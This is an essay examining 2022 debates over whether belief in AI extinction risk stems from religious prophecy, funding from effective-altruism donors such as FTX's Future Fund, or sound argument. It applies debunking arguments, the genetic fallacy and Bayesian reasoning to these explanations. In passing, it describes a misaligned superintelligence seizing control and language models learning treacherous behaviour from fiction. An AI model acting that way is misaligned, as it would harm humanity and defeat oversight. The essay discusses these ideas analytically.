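# The 2022 debate over whether belief in AI extinction comes from prophecy, fundraising or argument

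## What did critics say in 2022 about why people believe AI could end humanity?

Existential risk is the chance of an event that kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar candidates. Since about 2000, a group that started small and then grew fast has added artificial intelligence (AI) to the list, and by 2022 many of its members ranked it first. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence could permanently take control of the world from people. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, and it is misaligned if it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Many writers on the subject expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks, to arrive some time before superintelligence.

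Many critics disputed this argument on technical grounds. In 2022 some of them also asked why people accepted it, and suggested religion, money and the appeal of a good story as explanations.

The best-known advocate of the argument was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. MIRI is an AI safety organisation, which here means a charity, institute or company team whose stated purpose is to reduce harm from advanced AI. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, took up the cause and became one of its main sources of money. Its followers, who call themselves EAs, had become known for comparing charities that fight poverty and disease, but many had since concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was a better use of a donation or a career. Some researchers at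 the companies building the most capable systems, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, shared the worry.

### From the Future Fund to the collapse of FTX

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund to pay for projects that improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to the launch text, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the fund's team planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle distribute $1 billion. The team listed the safe development of AI first among its interests. It also offered budgets to independent grantmakers, who could use their own discretion to fund people the team had never heard of. Blockworks, in *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*, named FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, as the main financier of the fund's parent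 foundation.

Until then, the largest funder of EA projects had been Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *EA Updates for April 2022*, a newsletter for the movement, estimated that the Future Fund's plans would bring its funding to a similar level. So AI safety, which had mostly relied on one very rich donor, now had two.

The people who had worried longest were much more pessimistic. On April Fools' Day, Yudkowsky published a post known as "Death with Dignity" on LessWrong, the discussion site he had founded. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem in time, and that those working on it should aim to die with more dignity, by which he meant improving the odds of survival even slightly. The date left some readers unsure how literally to take him. Several wrote that the post had persuaded them to start working on the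 problem, while others expected it to crush people's morale. One reader described a brother who had decided not to bother with AI risk because Yudkowsky's circle looked to him like a cult, and the reader did not blame him. This is an everyday version of the religious explanation, since the brother judged the people making the argument without considering the argument itself.

In June Yudkowsky followed up with "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long numbered list of reasons to expect the first superintelligence to kill everyone. These two posts spread more widely than longer, more careful treatments. A reader of Trötzmüller's *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022) complained about meeting curious EAs who had read nothing else on the subject, and thought both posts were poor introductions even if they turned out to be true. Anyone who started with them read a forecast of doom before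 reading the reasoning for it.

In the summer of 2022, effective altruism organisations ran a contest with prizes for criticism of their own movement. On 31 August a pseudonymous author published an entry, *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, about the movement's reliance on Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune. AI came up only later, in the comments. The entry won no prize, but one panelist singled it out as a useful warning about depending on a few donors.

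FTX collapsed in November. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism who had sat on the Future Fund's team, wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that if the exchange had misused its customers' money, Bankman-Fried had ignored years of EA writing about honesty and integrity. The fund, which shut the same month, had made around $100 million in grants, according to *Future Fund*, an encyclopedia-style entry that EAs maintain. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) collected verdicts on the collapse. In one, the writer Erik Hoel said Bankman-Fried had until recently been the movement's biggest funder, and speculated that within a decade hardly anyone would use the name "effective altruism". "Biggest" is probably too strong, given Open Philanthropy's longer record, but the loss was large and very public, and it quickly made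 questions about money in the movement respectable.

### Gebru's essay in Wired

Timnit Gebru put those questions to a wide readership on 30 November in a WIRED essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020. That year, according to TIME, she refused to take her name off a paper about the dangers of large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

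She argues that a belief attracted money, and that the money shaped the field. EAs, she writes, have concluded that the most pressing problem in the world is to stop an AGI from exterminating humanity, so 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, ranks technical AI safety research and AI governance as its top two careers. She says billionaires including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the same goal. Musk, Thiel and other investors founded OpenAI with a pledge of $1 billion to build AGI that benefits everyone, and OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 set off a race to build ever larger models. Anthropic, which describes itself as a safety company, raised $704 million in 2021, most of it, in her account, from EA billionaires. The Future Fund sponsored a safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine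 learning conferences, with $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, a sum she had never seen in any academic discipline. EA grants also paid for recruitment at leading universities, where local chapters taught courses on AI safety.

In Gebru's view, the people who suffer from this are those whom existing AI systems already harm, through hateful text, disinformation, stereotyped images and the use of artists' work without consent. She objects to the neglect of these harms as much as to the work that the money funds.

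In the essay, she likens the EAs' aim to creating a benevolent god rather than a devil and calls the AGI apocalypse something "imagined by the privileged few", but she does not trace the idea to any religious source. Her evidence about funding is more specific. It makes a good case that a handful of donors could steer a research field, but it is much weaker as an explanation of why anyone believes in the danger in the first place. By her own account, the donors gave money because they, or the people advising them, were already worried. Her examples could explain how the belief spread once rich people held it, and why a young researcher in 2022 would have found it easier to get paid for work on AGI than for work on discrimination.

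Few of the replies took up that point. Someone copied the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and proposed a database of misinformation about EA in major news outlets. A second commenter called this a waste of time and dismissed such articles as bad-faith attacks. Only a third commenter engaged with what Gebru had written. This commenter accepted her case about present harms, denied that investors had captured safety research, and suggested that the best way to prove her wrong was to work on the harms she listed. In *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, by contrast, an EA who knew of her contempt for the movement still wanted people to give her and her former Google colleague Margaret Mitchell as much support as possible.

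### The thread that joined prophecy and money

Gebru wrote mainly about money, and the reader who mentioned a sceptical brother wrote about cults. A commenter on the Forum made both charges in one argument, under a repost of *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*. Participants mention recently cancelled prizes and a course with a 5 January application deadline, so the exchange took place in the last weeks of 2022, after FTX collapsed.

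The sceptic had taken that course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, which organisers in Cambridge ran as an introduction to the field. At first the sceptic gave the EA view the benefit of the doubt, assuming that anything puzzling in it reflected a beginner's ignorance. After spending a lot of time learning how AI works and what its researchers are trying to do, the sceptic no longer found the material convincing and thought it looked "quasi religious". In the sceptic's comparison, man creates an all-knowing and all-powerful being, which religions call God, and it rains down fire and brimstone on humanity for its original sin. That sin is imperfection, which people show by giving the machine an imperfect goal. The story reverses the roles of creator and creature but still ends in Armageddon. Believers expected this by about 2030, so the sceptic proposed that somebody study EA as psychologists had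 studied the Seekers, a small American group of the 1950s whose members went on believing after the flood they had predicted failed to come.

The sceptic also thought money helped explain why fellow students held on to their beliefs. They had ended the course with more questions than answers, yet some went on to seek jobs and grants in AI safety, and one won funding as a researcher while knowing, in the sceptic's judgement, very little about AI. They were pleasant people who would not change their minds even when someone pointed out the holes in their position. The sceptic said people also behave this way in religion and wherever a belief is tied to their income or reputation. On this account, a conflict of interest at the source of the funding distorts what the recipients come to think.

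Another participant had apparently objected that every field has interested parties, since the sceptic went on to explain how AI safety was different. The sceptic argued that engineers who oversell an AI product must eventually satisfy customers or investors, whose interests differ from their own. In AI safety, some funders are also the loudest advocates of the cause, and some are leading researchers in it, so nobody on the paying side has a reason to doubt it.

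There were two kinds of reply. One defender of the field pointed to its history. Twenty years earlier, only Yudkowsky and a handful of others had seen a problem. Fifteen years earlier, MIRI was so short of funds that ordinary supporters took well-paid jobs to donate to it. Ten years earlier, Holden Karnofsky, who went on to co-found Open Philanthropy, was arguing that the danger was not a big problem. The defender concluded that the money came because the field's arguments had won people over. Somebody had also offered huge prizes for arguments that the risk was small, but little of value had come in by the time the prizes were cancelled.

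This history seriously weakens the idea that people invented the danger to raise money, since for years there was hardly any money to raise. It does less to weaken the sceptic's actual claim that funding keeps newcomers in a belief they might otherwise drop.

In the other line of reply, a participant who did not work in AI safety professed to be happy to hear that there was nothing to worry about, and asked for a link to the best argument against the risk by a well-respected scholar. The participant said this should be easy to find if there were loads of such arguments, as the sceptic had claimed. The participant agreed that people cling to beliefs, but said the sceptic had so far only asserted that this applied to AI safety researchers in particular. The sceptic had also brought up COVID patients who denied the disease while dying of it. The participant replied that those patients had often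 dismissed the warnings about COVID as a quasi-religious death cult. Anyone can say that the other side's reasoning comes from ideology, and a listener learns nothing from this without already knowing who is right.

The sceptic declined, saying "I'm not going to do your homework for you", and admitted to having no special insight and possibly being wrong. Someone posted links to an article on what it means to align AI with human values and an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, but nobody in the thread discussed either.

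In the one brief exchange about substance, the defender, who had taken the same course, asked where it contained anything religious and suggested thinking of a dangerous AI as an unconscious optimiser or an indifferent natural process. The sceptic replied that religion was an analogy, but that the first reading in the course, a 2015 MIRI article, implicitly treated a superintelligence as omniscient and omnipotent, and that three of its four main claims could not be tested. The defender answered that no extinction claim can be tested that way, since nobody would be left to read the data, so one has to reason from evidence such as the evolution of human intelligence. The sceptic then sarcastically wished the believers luck in saving the world by their "infallible inferences". The defender replied that nobody claims to be infallible, and that a convincing case that there was nothing to worry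 about would be very welcome, but that the defender had seen nothing close to one.

The sceptic wanted to explain why people believe AI could end humanity, and had observed some of them first-hand, though only in one cohort of one course. The others wanted a reason to think the belief was false. Someone who reports how a group behaves doesn't have to provide a theory of machine intelligence. But the sceptic had also said that the material did not hold up, and it was reasonable to ask for an argument for that claim.

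### How common were these explanations?

Other exchanges from 2022 that join the two charges are hard to find. The debate was scattered, and most people who made one charge didn't make the other. On the Forum, *The AI Messiah* compared warnings about AGI with older announcements that a god-like being would soon arrive and bring either paradise or ruin. Its author said in the comments that the aim was to point out a resemblance, not to dissuade anyone from worrying. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* likened what the philosopher Toby Ord had written about AI to the end-times claims of some evangelicals, though its author still thought that AI posed a very real risk. Gebru concentrated on money, and the contest entry concentrated on cryptocurrency.

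Lukas Trötzmüller's interviews give a rough idea of how such explanations ranked among sceptics' doubts. By July 2022 he had interviewed 22 EAs who either thought it implausible that general AI would lead to human extinction, leaving aside its deliberate use to kill, or thought that the movement overrated AI safety. He found them by asking on Reddit, Facebook and two of the movement's Slack channels for people who considered the concerns overblown. Most were not experts. Just over half did no professional work with AI, and 60 per cent had spent 50 hours or less on AI safety in their lives. Trötzmüller himself believed the risk was substantial, and the interviews did not change his view much.

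He sorted what they told him under 37 headings, 20 on why extinction is implausible and 17 on why AI safety might be overrated as a cause. Only two concern motives or group culture. Most of the others are objections about the technology or priorities, such as that progress is slow, current methods lack some essential ingredient, chips and electricity set limits, people could switch the machine off, or the money would do more good elsewhere.

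Eight statements appear under the first of the two headings. One interviewee saw a cult around Yudkowsky. Another called AI safety the perfect "mind virus" for people in tech, because it tells them that their work is already the most important thing in history. One compared believers to medical students who think they have the diseases they are studying, and one suspected that nearly all the arguments go back to a few admired thinkers such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One described people chasing status who, after years of effort, had too much at stake to find the problem less serious. Under the other heading, a single interviewee said that when AI researchers ask a charitable movement to put "mounds of money" into the field that employs them, outsiders will wonder whether it is a swindle. The same person had come to think better of EA after meeting members who had nothing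 to gain from AI research.

Both headings come from the part of *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* about priorities, so these sceptics used suspicion of motives as a reason to spend less on AI safety, and hardly at all as a reason to think extinction impossible. The count shows how varied the objections were but not how many people held each one, because Trötzmüller kept no tally and told readers that his sample was biased in many ways. The sample also left out everyone outside the movement, and members are presumably less likely than outsiders to call it a cult or a racket.

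Fiction also came up, usually in passing. One interviewee said a well-known thought experiment, in which an AI turns all available matter into paperclips, was "entirely within the realm of sci-fi". Another had read enough of Yudkowsky's short stories and wanted to see the technical problems laid out. A commenter asked for research on how fiction increases or reduces fear of AI. A related worry was that language models, which are trained on many stories about AI systems plotting against humanity, might learn to behave like those systems. That could happen even if fiction had no effect on what people believe, so evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

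The explanation from prophecy is that people believe AI could end humanity because the idea repeats an old religious pattern, in which an all-powerful being arrives and either destroys the world or redeems it. The explanation from money is that people believe it, or state it more strongly than they otherwise would, because the organisations that employ and fund them benefit when the danger looks large. The explanation from stories is that people believe it because fiction has made machine rebellion familiar and easy to picture.

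## Does the origin of a belief show whether it is true?

Prophecy, money and fiction are proposed causes of the belief in AI extinction, but a belief's cause is not obviously a reason to reject it. A critic who wants to reject the belief because of its cause needs what philosophers call a debunking argument, the claim that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has nothing to do with its truth. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds such arguments in disputes about morality, religion, mathematics, colour and time.

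### How a debunking argument works

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, was writing about evolution and moral beliefs, but he first set out a form that fits any subject:

- Causal premise: a certain process explains why someone holds the belief.
- Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

If I decide what to believe by tossing a coin, my belief is unjustified, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the facts were. Self-interest and vanity are less random but can be just as unresponsive to the facts. Kahane's example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much. The explanation from money follows the same reasoning: researchers believe that AI could kill everyone because their salaries depend on it, and a salary would have that effect whether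 or not AI was dangerous, so their belief is unjustified.

The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some causes that are irrelevant to its truth. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and nobody thinks worse of relativity for that. The argument works only if the irrelevant cause explains the belief so fully that it leaves no role for anything that tracks the truth. A student might hear about AI risk only because a donor paid for a course on campus, then read the arguments and find them good. The donor's money would explain why the student looked at the question but not what the student concluded.

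People can also acquire a belief for a bad reason and keep it for a good one. Kahane contrasts this with rationalisation, in which the original motive also shapes the reasons that people find later. The sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum in effect accused fellow students of rationalising. That may be right, but one person's impression is not enough to show it. Kahane complains that writers in parts of the humanities and social sciences often make a surprising guess about the causes of a view, then treat the guess as established, and then treat the view as discredited. The sceptic did at least see that the guess needed evidence, and asked for somebody to study the movement.

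A successful debunking argument shows only that people lack a good reason for their belief, which may still be true. Disbelief in AI extinction may be open to the same kind of argument. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a motive to think the product safe, and most people would rather not believe that their children may die young. Debunking both views leaves open the question of whether AI will cause extinction.

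### The genetic fallacy

Calling a belief false merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. Nor would losing campaign contributions over it make the position right, however much we admired her courage. Similarly, the sacrifices of the supporters who kept MIRI running are good evidence that they were sincere but very little evidence that they were correct.

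Kahane's form avoids the fallacy because its conclusion is about justification, not truth. Klement argues that to conclude that a belief is false, a critic would have to show that its cause is anti-reliable, meaning that it produces false beliefs more often than true ones. Such causes are rare. Wishful thinking and a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, are both unreliable, but even the toy is right about half the time. Prophecy looks like a better candidate because every date that prophets have set for the end of the world has passed without incident, but this record is weak evidence because, as the defender on the Forum pointed out, nobody would have survived a correct prediction to report it.

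Klement also describes a case in which pointing to the causes of a belief is entirely fair. Suppose someone argues that AI must pose some real danger because so many able researchers fear it. This is already an argument about origins, because it works only if the best explanation of their fear is that they have noticed a real danger. A critic may answer that money or pressure to conform explains the fear better. If the critic is right, the argument fails, even though the danger may be real.

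The philosopher Maarten Boudry would give origins even more weight. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), he grants that the Nazi origins of public smoking bans are irrelevant, because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful. But few beliefs are so well supported. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you stop taking the claim seriously, even though the CIA could still be listening. Boudry concludes that there is no principled line between the reasons for a belief and its causes.

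I don't think that last step follows, because a proof is still valid if a drunk person found it, as Boudry accepts. His practical advice is still sound, and Kahane could agree with most of it. The origin of a belief matters more when the independent evidence for it is weaker. In 2022 the case for AI extinction was much weaker than the case against smoking, so it was reasonable to ask where the belief came from.

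### How much should a motive count?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger from AI is large, and then a charity that raises money on the danger sounds the alarm. The charity has a conflict of interest, meaning it gains from reaching or stating a particular conclusion. There is a 90 per cent chance it would sound the alarm if the danger were large, and a 60 per cent chance it would do so even if the danger were small.

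In 1,000 situations like this, the danger would be large in 100, and the charity would sound the alarm in 90 of those. The danger would be small in the other 900, and the charity would sound the alarm in 540 of those. Since 90 of the 630 alarms would be correct, a listener who hears one should raise their estimate of the chance that the danger is large from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

An inspectorate on a fixed budget, unlike the charity, would gain nothing from bad news. It too would sound the alarm with probability 0.9 if the danger were large, but with probability only 0.1 if it were small. It would give 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so a listener who hears an alarm should put the probability of a large danger at 50 per cent.

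Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (probability of an alarm if the danger is large ÷ probability of an alarm if it is small)

The starting odds are 1 to 9. The charity's alarm multiplies them by 1.5, which gives 1 to 6. The inspectorate's alarm multiplies the starting odds by 9, which gives even odds.

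| Who sounds the alarm | Probability if danger is large | Probability if danger is small | Listener moves from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Charity | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 14% |
| Someone who always follows the money | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |

The charity and the inspectorate are equally good at noticing a real danger, but the charity raises many more false alarms. Its warnings are therefore weaker evidence of danger. They would be evidence of safety only if the charity were more likely to sound the alarm when the danger was small than when it was large. In the table's last row, the alarm carries no information. Yudkowsky describes this extreme case in *The Bottom Line*, where an arguer writes down the highest bidder's preferred conclusion before looking for reasons, so the conclusion is evidence only of who paid more.

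The number of speakers also matters if they are independent. If ten charities with the same bias had each looked into the question separately, together they would raise the listener's estimate from 10 per cent to about 86. But if all ten were repeating what one donor or writer had told them, they would count as one, and the estimate should rise only to 14 per cent. So it matters whether nearly all the arguments go back to a few admired thinkers, as one of Trötzmüller's interviewees suspected.

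Nobody has measured the 0.6, and much of the dispute over funding is about how high it should be. Gebru's account of the funding would support a higher figure, while the years when almost nobody funded AI safety would support a lower one.

Weak arguments from a biased speaker can rationally lower a listener's confidence in the speaker's claim. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, treats arguments as data points, of which the listener sees only some. A listener who expects an advocate to present the best arguments first, and finds them weak, may conclude that the rest are no better. The sceptic on the Forum could fairly have reasoned this way about an introductory course, and so could the people who asked the sceptic for the best argument against the risk and got none.

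### When readers can check the argument themselves

So far the listener has had only the charity's word. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony, which a liar's reputation rightly damages, from an argument, whose validity has nothing to do with who offers it. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for part of the night and makes the pavement slippery. Knowing that it is night tells you something about the pavement, but once you know whether the sprinkler is on, the hour adds nothing. In the same way, an expert's opinion is useful because the expert has probably seen good arguments. If you have the arguments in front of you and can follow them, the opinion should hardly matter:

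P(claim is true | argument and expert's opinion) = P(claim is true | argument)

The same reasoning applies to motives. If readers can check every step of a proof, it doesn't matter that somebody paid the author to write it. Yudkowsky is an interested party, but readers can check this argument too without trusting him.

He admits that the equation never quite holds in practice. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and some steps depend on judgement that an outsider could acquire only through decades of experience. Both problems are serious for AI. In 2022 nobody could look up how fast a machine might improve itself, or whether its makers would notice in time that it had acquired the wrong aims, so people had to rely on judgement. Kahane thinks debunking arguments are strongest when people have no further reasons to give and only intuition remains,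 so a reader who can't check a premise needs to know something about the person asserting it.

The EA movement argued about this in 2022. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* noted that Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" had shaken people although it contained no substantial new argument, and took this as a sign that they were trusting him. That made his record relevant, and the author thought it showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. In his late teens and early twenties, for example, Yudkowsky had expected an emerging technology to kill everyone within a decade. A critic replied that people who break new ground will always have mixed records, and that we should trust them more about which ideas deserve attention than about exact probabilities. The author didn't deny that Yudkowsky was original, but answered that EAs already took the risk seriously, and that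 it now mattered a great deal to them whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5 per cent or 99.

I think the author has the stronger case in this exchange. Originality is a reason to read someone's arguments, but it doesn't ensure that their estimates are right. Still, a poor forecasting record doesn't answer the arguments in "AGI Ruin", which readers could assess for themselves.

### Arguments that nobody hears

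Checking the arguments you hear doesn't correct for the ones you never heard. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagines a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that tosses four, six and nine came up heads. What the listener should conclude depends on how the speaker chose which tosses to report. If the speaker picked those three in advance, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89 per cent. If the speaker listed every head, the other seven tosses were tails, and the chance is about 6 per cent.

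In January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote that a small, intelligent community had put a great deal of work into producing arguments that AI was dangerous, and that no community had put similar effort into looking for arguments that it wasn't. A newcomer who compares the two sets of arguments may find the case for danger stronger simply because more people worked on it. This can happen even if nobody is dishonest or greedy and every argument for danger survives inspection, which makes Sempere's objection better than most of the ones about money.

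One reply is that people can too easily dismiss any unwelcome argument by saying that somebody selected it, which Yudkowsky warns against. People who already oppose a view usually know the best arguments against it, so they have no reason to imagine that better ones were left out. A beginner who has heard only one side should therefore worry about selection far more than someone long familiar with the dispute.

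It also helps if someone looks for the missing arguments. Courts rely on this, with one side paid to find evidence that the other would leave out. Trötzmüller's interviews and the cancelled prizes were attempts to do the same for AI. If the prizes produced as little of value as the defender on the Forum claimed, that counts somewhat against Sempere, though the contest was short-lived and the other side has had two decades of work.

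How much of his worry remains depends on how easy it is to argue well for something false. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander says that when false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, the right response is to ignore how convincing they sound and keep your original opinion. The pseudonymous blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that for many false claims, an ordinary clever person can't make a convincing case. Both can be right about different subjects. Long verbal arguments about machines that don't yet exist seem closer to Alexander's description. It is harder to make an experiment support a chosen conclusion, because the result can contradict what the funder hoped to show, although the funder may still choose which results to publish.

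### Three tests

Claiming that a belief came from prophecy or fundraising requires evidence that the supposed source caused it. A resemblance between AI forecasts and the Book of Revelation doesn't show that anyone got the forecasts from there. A grant can't explain a belief that the recipient already held ten years before receiving it. It also matters whether the grant changed what people thought or only what they said in public.

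One way to assess the origin of a belief is to ask whether it would have produced the belief even if the belief were false. Fiction is the clearest case of a cause that didn't depend on the facts, because films about murderous robots would have frightened audiences even if real AI had been certain to stay harmless. Money is a less clear case. If donors gave because the arguments had persuaded them, and would have stopped if someone had refuted those arguments, then the funding depended partly on the evidence.

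In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recalls that the chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Chemists now have so much experimental evidence for the ring that the dream no longer matters. Independent grounds for the belief in AI extinction would have to come from the technical arguments, the behaviour of real systems, and the judgement of people who gain nothing by raising the alarm. If experiments showed that stories about treacherous machines make language models more treacherous, that would be a reason to think some of the fear of AI was justified, though it could easily be mistaken for a reason to dismiss the fear as something people picked up from fiction.

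## Is fear of AI extinction a form of millenarian prophecy?

Millenarianism is the expectation of an imminent upheaval that will replace the present order with a wholly different one. The word comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but scholars apply it well beyond Christianity. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) uses the historian Frederic Baumgartner's definition, a belief in a coming transformation of society that will change all things. Some scholars call this broad belief "millennialism" and use "millenarianism" only for the violent kind, in which a catastrophe makes way for the new age.

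Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has done the most to connect this tradition with AI. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: believers feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it. Most such movements also expect the end soon and think that it will spare only the worthy.

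Critics who call the fear of AI extinction millenarian may mean that its story has the same structure as millenarian prophecy, or that people came to believe in AI extinction because of religious ideas passed down from older sources. Anyone can check the first claim by reading both sets of texts. The second is harder to show, but a debunking argument needs it.

### How well does the pattern fit?

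People who join millenarian movements usually dislike the world they live in and look forward to its end. Geraci found the same mood in the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose popular books predicted that people would soon copy their minds into machines and live forever. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) summarises their complaint that people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think before they die. By contrast, most writers who warn of extinction want to protect the present world from AI. Yudkowsky is a partial exception. He doesn't welcome the catastrophe he predicts, but he would like humanity to settle other galaxies, and he told Vox for its 2025 article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* that superintelligence was the only way to get there.

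Predictions of an imminent break are easier to find. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes the alarm that followed when Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. But someone who gives a figure a little above 10 per cent thinks humanity will most likely survive the decade, which is odd for a prophecy. Yudkowsky's figure of 99.5 per cent, conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, is much closer to a prophet's certainty, though he refuses to name a date.

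Hardly anything in the extinction writings corresponds to the saved few of millenarian prophecy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, does see a parallel. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, he points out that both kinds of warning contain an "if" clause, since some people will survive if they are faithful, or if developers align AI with human values. But successful alignment would also save people who had dismissed the warnings, whereas repentance saves the person who repents. Thelot asks who gets into the new paradise, and answers that it will be those who can afford to upload their minds or leave the planet. This is a reasonable question to put to Kurzweil, but it has little to do with a machine that kills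 both rich and poor.

Thelot is more convincing about the figure of the saviour. In religious versions, God or a messiah steps in at the last moment, and in the AI version, a few technologists solve the alignment problem. People who think everyone's survival depends on their small circle may well develop the self-importance of a sect. The same could happen to the first doctors to notice an epidemic, so this feature is better evidence of how a group may behave than of whether its warning is sound.

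The comparison is weakest on the transformed world. In Revelation, a new heaven and a new earth follow the destruction. Thelot writes that in both stories the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". That misdescribes the fear of extinction, because extinction would rule out any paradise and people warn of it in order to prevent it. In a later book, *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* (excerpted in ThePrint), Geraci says that the Hollywood films people call apocalyptic are really "eschatological", because they show the end of one world without the start of a better one. By that standard, a prediction of human extinction isn't apocalyptic either.

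Many of the same writers do believe in a paradise, but as the alternative to extinction. On their view, a superintelligence with the right goals could end poverty, disease and perhaps death, while one with the wrong goals would kill everybody. Thelot's outline of the AI story combines the optimists' escape from mortal bodies, the pessimists' threat of extinction and, finally, the optimists' age of abundance. Someone who believes in both possible outcomes, as Yudkowsky does, comes fairly close to the full millenarian pattern, but mostly because of the belief in paradise.

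Hopes of an AI utopia therefore fit the millenarian pattern better than fears of extinction do. Moravec and Kurzweil wanted to escape the body, expected to do so soon and looked forward to a transformed world. The political scientist Jon Lindsay applies the comparison to the optimists. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he jokes that the AGI coming is nigh and says that reasonable people have begun to speculate openly about an AI utopia. A critic who distrusts warnings of extinction because they sound religious should distrust promises of utopia at least as much.

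### Did the belief come from religion?

In his 2010 article, Geraci says that belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds results from the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Jewish and Christian culture, and doesn't just resemble them. Part of his evidence is the number of parallels. Moravec and Kurzweil treat the mind as precious and the body as a burden, they rely on evolution where the ancient writers relied on God, and they expect to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Kurzweil also makes the connection himself, calling his work a "spiritual quest" and writing of the need for a new religion.

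Geraci's best evidence is a comparison with Japan. In Shinto, the indigenous religion, rocks, trees and manufactured objects can all have spiritual power. Shinto priests often performed a ceremony when Japanese factories received their first industrial robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. Japanese people welcomed robots into ordinary life, and the Western story of escaping into a machine was much less prominent there. Geraci infers that religious surroundings affect what people expect from technology. This is plausible, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and he can't separate the effect of religion from the effects of those differences.

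Geraci is less clear about how the influence worked. Nearly all the authors he discusses reject the God of the Bible, and he says they use religious themes to give their books cultural authority. If so, the themes may have made their ideas more attractive to readers without being their source. His book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, drew on interviews with people in the field. But according to its publisher's summary, he found their rhetoric "strikingly similar" to that of the older traditions, which is again a claim about resemblance.

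An even bigger difficulty is that Geraci's main subjects weren't afraid. Moravec thought that antisocial software would sell poorly and that manufacturers would soon stop making it. Evidence that religion inspired his optimism isn't evidence that it inspired anyone's fear of extinction, so anyone who uses Geraci's work against that fear still has to show that religion inspired it.

Part of that link exists. Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence, according to the Vox article. Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the worry, had earlier written an essay on why he would want to become posthuman. So the fear developed partly among people who had shared the hope, and they still expected machines to far surpass human beings. Yudkowsky says he changed his mind about the outcome after studying AI more closely and concluding that nobody knew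 how to steer it. Religion may have indirectly influenced the expectation, but it doesn't explain why people who had looked forward to superintelligence came to dread it.

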